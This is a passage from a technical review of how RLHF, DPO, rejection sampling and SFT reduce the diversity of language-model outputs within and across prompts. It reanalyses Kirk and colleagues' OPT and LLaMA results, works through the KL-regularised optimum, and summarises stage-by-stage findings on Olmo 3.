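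The control is also imperfect, because best-of-16 can move only a limited distance from the SFT model. Choosing the best of sixteen draws can make a response at most sixteen times as likely, so the KL divergence from the sampled distribution is at most ln 16, or about 2.8. The chart of the PPO run's KL divergence has an axis marked up to 15. RLHF may therefore have narrowed the pool because it optimised much harder for the same reward, rather than because reinforcement learning narrows outputs in a way that selection does not. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence would help separate these explanations.

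NLI diversity did not differ meaningfully between the LLaMA models, either within or across prompts. Kirk and colleagues took this to mean that all the models are equally diverse "in a logical sense".

### OPT: the numbers

Kirk and colleagues did print scores for the OPT experiments. Unlike in the LLaMA runs, they trained each OPT model on roughly half of the data, split in one of three ways: posts shorter than the median, posts with below-median sentiment, or posts from the forum r/relationships. The printed scores are averages over the three splits. The best-of-N baseline used 64 samples for OPT, compared with 16 for LLaMA.

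Each cell below gives the SFT score followed by the RLHF score.

| OPT size | Per-prompt EAD | Cross-prompt EAD | Per-prompt embedding distance | Cross-prompt embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.81 → 0.15 | 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.50 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 0.63 |
| 350M | 0.80 → 0.15 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.46 → 0.12 | 0.73 → 0.71 |
| 1.3B | 0.81 → 0.13 | 0.87 → 0.86 | 0.48 → 0.15 | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| 2.7B | 0.80 → 0.16 | 0.87 → 0.86 | 0.45 → 0.13 | 0.74 → 0.70 |
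| 6.7B | 0.79 → 0.07 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.45 → 0.06 | 0.73 → 0.73 |

The contrast is most striking in the largest model, whose per-prompt embedding distance fell from 0.45 to 0.06 while its cross-prompt distance stayed at 0.73. Repeated summaries of the same post had lost nearly all their variety, but comparing one summary per post would not reveal this loss.

A per-prompt EAD of 0.07 is close to the minimum. Sixteen identical copies of a short text would score about 0.06, because they contain one-sixteenth as many different n-grams as sixteen texts with nothing in common. The 6.7B model therefore wrote almost the same summary sixteen times. The smaller RLHF models scored between 0.13 and 0.16, which means their sixteen summaries had about as many different n-grams as two or three unrelated ones. Both per-prompt scores are about half as high at 6.7B as at any smaller size, although Kirk and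 colleagues write that diversity does not change much with model size.

At 125M the pool did narrow, from 0.73 to 0.63 on embedding distance and from 0.86 to 0.69 on EAD. At no other size did cross-prompt EAD move by more than 0.01. However, the reward model at 125M was no better than guessing. In a separate test of layer freezing, the 125M reward model with 80% of its layers frozen agreed with the annotators 48.2% of the time, and the 350M one 49.8%, compared with 75.8% for the LLaMA reward model. The largest cross-prompt drop in the study therefore comes from a model trained against a score almost unrelated to human preferences. It shows that optimising a poor reward can narrow the pool, as in Christiano's wedding-party anecdote, but is weak evidence about the effect of optimising for human preferences.

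The NLI scores look different in the OPT and LLaMA families. Within prompts, they fell under RLHF at every OPT size, for example from 0.26 to −1.08 at 125M and from 0.06 to −1.54 at 6.7B. Near-copies would be expected to lower the scores because they entail one another. In the LLaMA charts, the per-prompt scores for all systems are around 0.90 and differ by a few thousandths. Across prompts, the OPT scores for RLHF rose with model size, from 0.05 at 125M to 0.32 at 6.7B, where they equalled the SFT score.

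The scores for the two families also seem to be on different scales. An average over pairs that score 1, 0 or −1 cannot be lower than −1, so −1.54 must come from a sum or some other scaling. The LLaMA scores would make sense if most pairs were neutral and neutral pairs counted as 1, as they seem to in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. The LLaMA result may then reflect the classifier, which was given individual sentences sampled from the summaries, more than the summaries' logical variety. The contrast between the families is a reason to give the NLI results little weight in either direction.

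### The gap between the two distances

Subtracting per-prompt distance from cross-prompt distance measures how much the outputs depend on the prompt, by the variance identity for embeddings. Kirk and colleagues did not do this subtraction, so the gaps and expected values below are calculated from their rounded averages.

| OPT size | Gap, SFT | Gap, RLHF | RLHF cross-prompt distance expected from tighter samples alone | RLHF cross-prompt distance reported |
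|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 350M | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 1.3B | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 2.7B | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 6.7B | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

The gap between cross-prompt and per-prompt diversity is about twice as large after RLHF at every model size. At 6.7B, it rises from 0.28 to 0.67. Differences between posts account for 38% of the cross-prompt distance in the SFT model and 92% after RLHF, and the rest is variation among samples for the same post. The outputs pooled across posts are as spread out as they were before RLHF.

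The fourth column shows the cross-prompt distance expected from tighter samples alone, which lower that distance as noted earlier. The calculation multiplies the SFT model's average similarity across prompts by the factor by which similarity within prompts grows. At 6.7B, the SFT model's similarity across prompts is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, and similarity within prompts rises from 0.55 to 0.94, a factor of 1.71. The expected similarity across prompts is therefore 0.27 × 1.71 = 0.46, a distance of 0.54.

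The reported distance is 0.73, well above that, and the distances at the other four sizes also exceed their expected values. So RLHF reduced the random variation around each post's typical summary and, by this measure, also moved the typical summaries of different posts further apart. One possible reason is that the SFT model at temperature 1 sometimes strayed from the subject of the post. Those samples could pull every post's average towards the same generic content, and RLHF may have removed them. The paper doesn't test this explanation. The calculation also assumes that the spread of samples shrank by a similar factor for every post.

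### Whether the small drop shows mode collapse

Kirk and colleagues argue that the cross-prompt drop, though small, can be taken as evidence of the "mode collapse" that janus described. They believe they are the first to rigorously demonstrate that RLHF specifically causes such collapse across prompts. In the appendix on OPT, they make the stronger claim that RLHF models tend to produce certain topics or content "regardless of the input".

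The evidence for this reading comes from the LLaMA results. Cross-prompt diversity fell on two metrics, as it would if training pulled outputs towards one style. The control that used the same reward model did not show this drop.

However, the same pattern would appear without any common style if outputs for the same prompt simply became more similar to each other. The chart axes suggest that LLaMA's per-prompt embedding distance fell from roughly 0.40 to 0.30 and that its SFT cross-prompt distance was roughly 0.77. With those values, the per-prompt change alone would lower the cross-prompt distance by about 0.04, and the actual drop seems to be no larger. These figures are too rough to settle whether a common style also contributed, but they show that a small drop can occur without one.

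The OPT results fit the mode-collapse reading even less well. The appendix describes RLHF models as "consistently" less diverse than SFT models on embedding distance, but the table shows a tie at 6.7B. At that size, best-of-64 scored 0.71, slightly below RLHF's 0.73, so the contrast between RLHF and the control is reversed. The gaps between typical summaries of different posts were also larger after RLHF, which counts against the claim about topics, because they would have shrunk if the 6.7B model tended to write about the same things regardless of the post.

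These scores also can't rule out a common style. All 500 prompts asked for a summary of a Reddit post, and more than half of the posts in the dataset come from r/relationships. Summaries of such posts should share some features, and a model that wrote every summary to one pattern might still score high on embedding distance because the posts differ in subject. The experiment included no other kinds of request, such as recipes, letters or explanations, so it could not detect a pattern that carries over from one kind to another.

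In the slides for their conference talk, Kirk and colleagues illustrate low diversity with near-identical openings such as "Please help with…", "Please help me…", and "Please assist me…". However, none of the three metrics measures openings separately. Testing for a shared style would require measuring a feature of style directly, such as the first few words.

Later papers often don't mention the difference in size between the two drops. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, for instance, says the study found that RLHF reduces diversity both per input and across inputs. That is accurate for LLaMA on two of the metrics, but it omits that one drop was many times larger than the other and that the smaller one disappeared in the largest OPT model.

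### A stronger KL penalty did not help

The SFT model is much more diverse within prompts, so a heavier KL penalty should preserve more diversity but lower reward somewhat. Kirk and colleagues tested this by training LLaMA with the penalty coefficient β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0.

Higher penalties instead lowered per-prompt diversity and generally made the summaries worse. The appendix reports a loss of both per-prompt and cross-prompt diversity, while the main text mentions only the per-prompt loss.

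This result is puzzling because, with a large enough penalty, the best solution is for the RLHF model to match the SFT model exactly, including its diversity. If training finds the best solution, the trend must reverse at some value of β, so either that value is above 1.0 or PPO did not find the best solution. The paper does not explain the result. Since β alone may not reliably indicate how far each trained model moved from the SFT model, a plot of diversity against the final KL divergence would be more informative than one against β.

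Two other papers found what the theory predicts. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compared penalties of 0.05 and 0.075, both for standard RLHF and for a variant designed to increase diversity. For both methods, the higher penalty increased diversity and lowered the reward model's scores. The paper measured diversity by averaging several metrics, including EAD and Sentence-BERT similarity. *SuperHF* (2023) varied the penalty from 0 to 0.5 in a method that replaces reinforcement learning with repeated supervised training. Without a penalty, the model collapsed to very similar completions. At 0.35, the similarity between completions was almost the same as for the base LLaMA model, and the reward was only slightly lower.

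Neither paper replicates the sweep by Kirk and colleagues, because the first covers a narrow range of penalties and the second uses a different training algorithm. Still, they make it unlikely that stronger KL penalties generally reduce diversity. The sweep is better read as a sign that changing the penalty's weight is an unreliable way to control diversity in at least one ordinary PPO setup.

### No difference in instruction following

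Kirk and colleagues also ran initial diversity tests on models that follow general instructions, a task much closer to what a chat assistant does. The models came from AlpacaFarm, an earlier project that had trained SFT and RLHF versions of LLaMA 7B. The tests showed no meaningful differences in diversity, and the paper gives no scores for them. It concentrates on summarisation because that task has "the most compelling results". *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites the null result alongside the drops in diversity on summarisation.

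Kirk and colleagues offer length as an explanation. They suspect that their metrics suit short outputs, such as a single sentence, whereas answers to instructions are generally much longer. RLHF models also tend to write longer answers than other models, and most diversity metrics change with length, which could hide a real difference. This is plausible for embedding distance, because Sentence-BERT compresses a long answer into the same number of values as a short sentence. It is less convincing for EAD, which was designed to correct for length.

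Another possibility is that AlpacaFarm's SFT model had less variety for RLHF to remove. It learned from responses written by text-davinci-003, a post-trained OpenAI model, whereas the summarisation models learned from the summaries in the Reddit dataset. If text-davinci-003's responses varied little, the SFT model would have learned to vary little too. Results on Olmo 3 are consistent with this, since one line of its models lost most of its diversity when SFT trained it to imitate two other models. Kirk and colleagues did not measure diversity before SFT, so their results cannot show how much either SFT model had already lost.

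## Why AI feedback can move the two separately

In AI feedback, a language model judges the responses, whereas people judged them in the experiments by Kirk and colleagues. Developers can repeat AI feedback over many prompts and several rounds. The judge compares responses to the same prompt, so training does not directly reward differences between responses to different prompts. If the judge also rewards certain stylistic features regardless of the prompt, those features can spread to every kind of response. How much per-prompt and cross-prompt diversity each fall therefore depends on what the judge rewards.

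### One round of training

A typical round has four steps:

1. The current model generates several responses to a prompt, say sixteen.
2. The judge scores each response or compares them in pairs.
3. The training software keeps the response with the highest score (rejection sampling) or pairs it with the one that has the lowest (DPO). Reinforcement learning uses all sixteen scores.
4. Training makes the preferred responses more probable.

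The next round starts from the updated model. DPO usually pairs the best response with the worst, according to *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

The judge's instructions are often generic. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (2024) used GPT-4 to label pairs of responses to conversational prompts. For each pair, GPT-4 received one instruction about helpfulness and harmlessness, drawn at random from a set of 16 that was the same for every prompt. It then reasoned about the two responses before naming the better one.

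Developers can also train a reward model on such labels. The usual formula, which *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) sets out, gives the probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ for prompt x as

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Only the difference between the two rewards counts, so any amount added to the reward of every response to a prompt cancels out. It also cancels out in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which subtracts the average score of a prompt's samples from each score and then divides by the standard deviation of those scores.

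The total loss is an average over prompts, and each term involves only one prompt. Suppose all sixteen answers to a request for soup and all sixteen to a request for a resignation letter open with the same sentence. No term compares the two sets, so the loss does not penalize the overlap between them.

Prompts do affect one another indirectly, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) observed this in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, when they trained two models on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every sample for a problem is wrong, all the scores are equal and training on that problem doesn't favour any answer. If problems didn't affect one another, the model would therefore keep the base model's full range of answers to it. But training produced fewer distinct answers to unsolved problems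 than the base model did with the same number of samples. Song and colleagues concluded that narrowing on solved problems had carried over to unsolved ones.

The count of distinct answers to each problem measured per-prompt diversity. A common opening could presumably also spread across prompts through shared weights, but a count of final answers would not detect it.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

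The RLHF objective, average reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), has an exact best solution for each prompt. With π_ref as the reference model, that solution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r = β · ln(π*/π_ref) + β · ln Z(x), and substitute the result into the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel, leaving

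β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training cannot change the first term, and the second term reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity. Lanchantin and colleagues note that PPO and DPO both build on this objective, so the formula applies to either method if training reaches the optimum.

For two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) drops out:

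π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [ π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ] · exp( [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β )

A reward difference of 1 multiplies the ratio by about 7.4 when β is 0.5, and by about 485 million when β is 0.05, the weight Kirk and colleagues used in their main runs.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue from this formula that a loss of diversity can be the correct solution to the training problem, whichever algorithm solves it. They identify two common settings where this tends to happen. One is a low β, which turns small differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. The other is equal rewards, such as a score of 1 for every correct answer.

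Equal rewards are a problem because they preserve the reference model's preferences among correct answers. Suppose the reference model gives one correct solution a probability of 0.09 and another 0.01, and all its other answers are wrong. Training can remove the wrong answers, but the correct ones keep their ratio of nine to one, so they end up near 0.9 and 0.1. Lowering β doesn't change that ratio. The formula adds no new bias between the two solutions here, but it preserves the old one in a model that now gives almost no other answers.

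GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good but improbable responses until all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. In the example, with β at 0.5, the rarer solution would need an extra reward of 0.5 · ln 9, or about 1.1. They report that the method improved diversity without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimum gives every response a probability above zero if the reference model does. This is true but of little practical help, since a response whose odds have fallen by a factor of 485 million will not appear in any ordinary sample. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more accurately says that the penalty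 opposes collapse and needs careful tuning.

These results all concern the distribution of responses to one prompt. They explain why per-prompt diversity can fall, but they don't determine whether responses to different prompts converge on the same features or different ones.

### Fit to the prompt and style

That depends on the reward. Write it as a sum:

r(x, y) = a(x, y) + s(y)

Here a(x, y) is the part that depends on how well the response fits the prompt, and s(y) is the part that depends on the response alone, such as a bonus for bullet points or a friendly opening. The optimum then becomes

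π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( a(x, y)/β ) · exp( s(y)/β )

The factor for fit is different for each prompt. It concentrates the soup responses around a good soup recipe and the resignation responses around a good letter. Per-prompt diversity falls, while cross-prompt diversity can stay the same as long as the best responses differ from prompt to prompt. (If every prompt is a yes-or-no question with the answer "yes", a perfect fit narrows the pool too.)

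The style factor is the same function for every prompt, so it makes the same features more common in recipes, letters and explanations. Strong enough pressure therefore narrows the pool of outputs across prompts as well.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) similarly split reward into a "prompt-free" and a "prompt-related" part. They argue that ordinary reward models tend to neglect the prompt, since training only widens the gap in reward between the chosen and the rejected response. A reward model can often widen that gap from the responses alone, without using the prompt. In toy experiments, the prompt-free part of the gap reflected the reward model's bias about response-only features, and the prompt-related part reflected preferences that generalised. They then used the prompt-free part to prioritise training examples.

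A style preference can only act on differences among the samples for a prompt. If all sixteen responses open the same way, the bonus for that opening cancels out. If the model never uses an opening, the optimal policy still gives it zero probability, however large the bonus.

### An opening used 10% of the time

Suppose a model starts 10% of its responses with "Great question!", whatever the prompt. The judge gives responses with this opening a bonus of 1, β is 0.5, and the rest of the reward doesn't depend on the opening.

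The odds of the opening are 0.1 to 0.9, or 0.111. One round of training multiplies them by exp(1/0.5), which is about 7.39, so they become 0.82 and the opening's share rises to 45%. A second round that uses the new model as its reference multiplies the odds by the same factor, raising them to 6.07 and the share to 86%.

The probability that responses to two different prompts both open with "Great question!" is the square of the share of responses that open that way. The opening match rate for this phrase therefore rises from 1% to 20% and then to 74%.

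To compare this with a reward for fit, suppose the model has ten openings, including "Great question!", and at first uses each equally often for every prompt. One judge always gives the bonus to "Great question!". Another gives it to whichever opening suits the prompt, and each opening suits a tenth of the prompts. The table shows the entropy of the openings in bits and the match rate over all ten openings.

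| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the favoured opening for a prompt | 10% | 45% | 86% |
| Per-prompt entropy, either judge | 3.32 | 2.73 | 1.04 |
| Pooled entropy, reward for fit | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Pooled entropy, reward for style | 3.32 | 2.73 | 1.04 |
| Opening match rate, reward for fit | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Opening match rate, reward for style | 10% | 24% | 74% |

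Repeated samples for one prompt narrow by exactly the same amount under both judges, so measuring per-prompt diversity alone could not distinguish them. With the reward for fit, the pool of outputs across prompts keeps all its variety, and prompt dependence rises from 0 to 2.29 bits. With the reward for style, the pool narrows as much as the outputs for each prompt do, and prompt dependence stays at 0.

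The second round has this effect because it uses the new model as its reference. If the original model remained the reference, further training with the same bonus would leave the share at 45%. If the reward stays the same, resetting the reference after each of n rounds changes the optimum as much as dividing β by n, so two rounds at β = 0.5 have the same optimum as one round at 0.25. Several rounds with a moderate penalty can therefore produce the low-β collapse that GX-Chen and colleagues describe.

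Small preferences accumulate in the same way. A bonus of 0.1 would raise the opening's share from 10% to only 12% in one round, but to 45% after ten such rounds.

Best-of-N selection can work faster. Suppose 10% of a model's responses begin with "Great question!" and the judge always picks one of these when it can. Best-of-16 then returns that opening whenever at least one of the sixteen samples has it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. If rejection sampling trained the model to reproduce the selected responses exactly, 81% of its responses would have the opening at the start of the next round, and best-of-16 would then select it almost every time. This is an extreme case, since real judges also weigh the rest of the response.

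A judge that doesn't favour any particular opening can still narrow each prompt's distribution. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a procedure in which the model's reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that response, and the reference resets every round. With this reward, the formula for the optimum raises each response's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and then rescales the results. If β is 0.5, the power is 3, and two responses with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 move to 0.77 and 0.23 after one round, and to 0.97 and 0.03 after two. Each prompt's distribution sharpens around the responses that were already most probable. Whether the pool narrows depends on how much those responses have in common across prompts.

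### Evidence on judges' style preferences

The worked example assumes a preference that applies to every prompt. Researchers have documented several preferences that may fit this description, mostly in reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) collects reported biases towards long responses, many paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") and words copied from the prompt. Most of these features can be counted without reference to the prompt. Copied words are an exception, and a bias towards them should make responses to different prompts less alike.

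Some judges also favour the output of particular models. *CHARM* (2025) took many models' answers to 805 questions and compared the scores reward models gave them with the answering models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between responses. Some models scored higher than users' votes justified, and all of these had gone through preference optimisation. A leaderboard that uses a language model as judge showed a similar trend. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models have a slight but statistically significant preference for text from the base model, or model family, they were trained from. Both results are consistent with a preference for a recognisable style, because a bias towards one model across hundreds of different questions must depend on something its answers share. However, neither result identifies the features responsible.

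The size of the style component is less certain. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a slight preference for longer and more positive responses, too weak on its own to explain the reward models' decisions. When it added simple features to the reward models, toxicity and the similarity between prompt and response were the most informative, and length contributed modestly. Similarity to the prompt is a crude measure of fit, so this result suggests that fit matters a good deal to these scores. Even a slight style preference, though, is enough to matter over many rounds or at a low β.

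An average preference for a feature may also not be shared across prompts. A judge might reward bullet points in answers to how-to questions and penalise them in letters of condolence. On a test set with many how-to questions, the average would suggest a general preference for bullet points, although much of it would belong to the fit component. Showing that a preference is shared requires measuring it separately for different kinds of prompt.

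In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues describe image models that converged on a single style or on overexposed pictures after training against a reward model. They attribute this to over-optimisation of the reward model's biases and report that correcting the reward signal helped preserve diversity. This supports the idea that a reward's bias can become a house style, but it is not direct evidence about text because their reward models learned to judge pictures.

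### Diversity over repeated rounds

Several studies have measured diversity over repeated rounds of selection and training, but most based the reward on checking the answer rather than on an AI judge.

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, compared repeated SFT on a model's own correct answers, which is a form of rejection sampling, with repeated DPO and with a mixture of the two. To test diversity, they sampled 50 answers per problem from Mistral-7B, a small open model, after each round. They scored each problem's answers separately, so they measured per-prompt diversity. Under all three methods, the answers became less varied in wording, meaning and equations over the rounds. Diversity fell among both correct and incorrect answers, so the drop was not just a result of more answers being right.

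In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) also trained Mistral-7B, using up to six rounds of DPO on two sets of maths problems. The reward was again a match with the known answer, and the scores again measured per-prompt diversity. With the standard procedure, diversity fell steadily, and it fell further when the model generated 50 candidates per question than when it generated 10. On the easier problem set, the share of distinct n-grams among correct answers was 0.345 with 10 candidates and 0.309 with 50, each measured at its most successful round.

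Qin and colleagues then chose the training pairs for variety. With 50 candidates, this raised the score from 0.309 to 0.440, while accuracy fell only from 71.8% to 71.6%. Much of the narrowing therefore came from which correct answers went into the training pairs and was not necessary for higher accuracy.

Continuously updating the training samples seems to reduce per-prompt diversity further. Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random character with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, and counted the different values in 10,000 responses to that one prompt. DPO on a fixed set of samples lowered this diversity, and online DPO, which uses fresh samples from the current model at each training step, lowered it more. In online DPO, the training samples become less varied as the model's responses do.

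The reward in this experiment only checked that the output had the right format, so every valid character scored the same. At the exact optimum, the relative frequencies of valid characters would not have changed. Their distribution still narrowed, which suggests that training on a limited number of samples can reduce diversity beyond what the KL formula predicts.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) found no collapse in per-prompt diversity after training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 1,000 steps with DPO and GRPO. It counted functionally different responses, ignoring differences irrelevant to the task. The count sometimes rose, even though β was only 0.01 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO. The starting model had already been through post-training, and 1,000 steps may have left it far from the optimum. Still, a low β does not guarantee a visible collapse in practice.

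The clearest cross-prompt figures come from *RAFT* (2023), which applied repeated rejection sampling to LLaMA 7B using a reward model trained on human labels. In each round, LLaMA generated several responses per prompt and was trained on the best one. *RAFT* computed distinct-2 over the pooled responses to 4,608 test prompts.

The result depended on the temperature at which the model generated its training candidates. With eight candidates at a temperature of 1, distinct-2 rose from the SFT model's 0.250 to 0.263. At a temperature of 0.7, it fell below the SFT model's score, to 0.230. Responses at the lower temperature were about 11% longer than the SFT model's, which tends to lower the score, so the true decline in variety may be smaller. At a temperature of 1, the lengths were almost equal, so the small rise is more reliable.

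Selecting from varied candidates thus left the pool's wording at least as varied as before, much as best-of-16 did in Kirk and colleagues' experiments. However, distinct-2, like EAD, barely changes when outputs share an opening. *RAFT* also did not report per-prompt diversity, so its results cannot show whether per-prompt and cross-prompt diversity changed differently.

None of these studies measured both kinds of diversity on the same models over rounds of AI feedback. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* follows Olmo 3 through different training stages, not through repeated rounds with one judge. The claim that a judge's preferences about fit mainly reduce per-prompt diversity, while its preferences about style reduce both kinds, is therefore an inference from the form of the training objective and evidence of style biases in reward models. The measured declines over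 rounds support only the claim about per-prompt diversity, and they mostly come from training that rewards correct answers.

### Remedies that compare responses to one prompt

Most proposed remedies also work within a single prompt. Lanchantin and colleagues changed how DPO selects its pairs, using the most unusual high-reward response to a prompt as the preferred one and the most common low-reward response as the rejected one. In the character experiment, this gave up to 45.6% more diversity than online DPO.

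*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to answer each prompt in six roles and rewards each response for differing from the other five. A response earns this reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on the scores of five responses from the original model to the same prompt.

These methods directly target per-prompt diversity, but their diversity scores would not penalise a model that used the same six styles for every prompt, like assistant C in the earlier example. Preventing this would require a term that compares responses across prompts. The dialogue method of Li and colleagues included such a term, which penalised generic replies. It applied when the system chose its reply, but a similar term in the reward would directly oppose a style preference that all prompts share.

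## Where in post-training repeated samples become alike

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (April 2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras followed Olmo 3 from its base model through every later stage, whereas Kirk and colleagues started their comparison at SFT.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of 7 billion parameters each, all from the same base model. Models in the Think line are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, while those in the Instruct line answer directly. Both lines go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Six other models, called RL-Zero, were trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone.

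The 15 tasks include summaries, code, maths, stories and questions on contested values. Most have 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning and scored only the final answers.

The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
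|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, so sixteen answers to one prompt were equivalent to fewer than two distinct answers.

Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 makes these losses look slightly smaller. Olmo's developers recommend a temperature of 1 for the base model, and using 0.6 instead lowered its embedding distance by 11% on average. That reduction is far too small to account for a drop of 62%.

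### What the models copied in SFT

Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the about 2.3 million worked examples in the Think line's SFT data. A model trained only on examples from two similar models learns to answer roughly as they would. Karouzos and colleagues offer this as the reason for the steep drop, and they advise developers who value diversity to use training examples from more sources.

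The Instruct line's 38% is the net loss after two rounds of SFT, because its SFT started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. The second round used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. So SFT can widen a model's answers to one prompt as well as narrow them, as one would expect if the model moves towards the variety in its data.

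The two datasets differ in more than the number of teachers, however, because the Instruct data also leaves out the reasoning and adds examples of calling software functions. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own. They also write that Think-SFT lost more than Instruct-SFT on all 15 tasks, but the scores in their appendix show two exceptions. Instruct-SFT lost more on IFEval, a test of following format instructions (51% against 45%), and on WildBench, a set of real user requests (61% against 52%). A cleaner test would train two copies of the base model on the same prompts, one with answers from two teachers and the other with answers from ten.

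*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test. The researchers asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time", had a language model label each story's location, genre and six other attributes, and measured the entropy of the labels. The more closely a model fitted its SFT data, the less varied its stories were. Adding more SFT examples also reduced the variety.

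They then had their models write a short description of the content before each response. The models learned to write these descriptions in pretraining, and SFT trained only the response, so the choice of content stayed close to what pretraining produced. On the story task, this closed about 85% of the diversity gap between a standard SFT model and the base model, at a size of 2.5 billion parameters. An improvement this large suggests that narrow content in the SFT data is an important cause of the collapse.

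### Reasoning switched off

The Think models also differ from the Instruct models in reasoning before they answer, and this format might itself make their answers alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by giving the Think models an empty reasoning block, which made them answer immediately. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the collapse lies in the model's weights, not in the format.

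Their per-task scores support this for maths and for questions about values, but not for summaries. When the final Think model summarised Reddit posts without reasoning, its embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The distance also rose clearly on both sets of news articles. But the summaries got worse. On Reddit posts, an AI judge preferred 13% of them to a reference summary, down from 38%. Some of the regained variety may therefore come from mistakes, but the claim that format never matters is still too strong.

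### Preference pairs and the judge

DPO removed far more diversity from the Instruct line than from the Think line, and only the Instruct line's preference data included pairs that a GPT model had judged. The judge could explain the difference, but the design cannot separate its effect from several others.

Think-DPO used about 200,000 preference pairs and Instruct-DPO about 260,000. The Instruct pairs came from the same pool of prompts but with reasoning mode turned off, and they also included multi-turn conversations and the GPT-judged pairs. The two lines were also very different before DPO. Karouzos and colleagues did not train a version without the judged pairs, or one in which people labelled the same pairs. Any of these differences, alone or combined, could have caused the larger drop.

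Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the starting point. They argue that the Think model had so little variety left after SFT that DPO had little to remove. They suggest that both responses in a preference pair were then close to what the model would write anyway, so the training signal was weak. The lower starting variety explains part of the difference, but Think-DPO also removed a smaller share of what was left, 4 points out of 38 (about 11%), compared with 23 out of 62 (about 37%) for Instruct-DPO. A weak training signal could explain the rest, though the paper does not check how closely the pairs resembled the model's own answers. Training each SFT checkpoint on the other line's preference data would show how much of the difference depends on the data and how much on the starting point.

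### Reinforcement learning

Both lines used the same kind of reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, but the Think line regained a little diversity, mainly on code and summaries, while the Instruct line lost a little more. Some tasks changed much more than these averages. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DPO raised the Instruct line's diversity by 21% of the base model's level, and reinforcement learning then cut it by 37%.

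RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless when SFT and DPO do not come first. Most of these models had changed little in other ways too, and a model that still writes much like the base model will naturally keep most of its variety. Most answered between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time.

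How much diversity a model kept also depended on the reward. The RL-Zero model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and the one rewarded for passing code tests kept 88%.

### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

Some loss of variety is an improvement, because the model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a model solves a maths problem correctly in eight of sixteen attempts, always by the same method, and makes a different mistake in each of the other eight. If training gets it to apply that method correctly every time, all sixteen answers become alike, although the correct answers are no less varied than before.

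To separate real narrowing from the effect of removing errors, Karouzos and colleagues computed embedding distance twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all sixteen responses and once over only the correct ones. The drop in distance that remains among correct responses is real narrowing, and the rest comes from removing errors.

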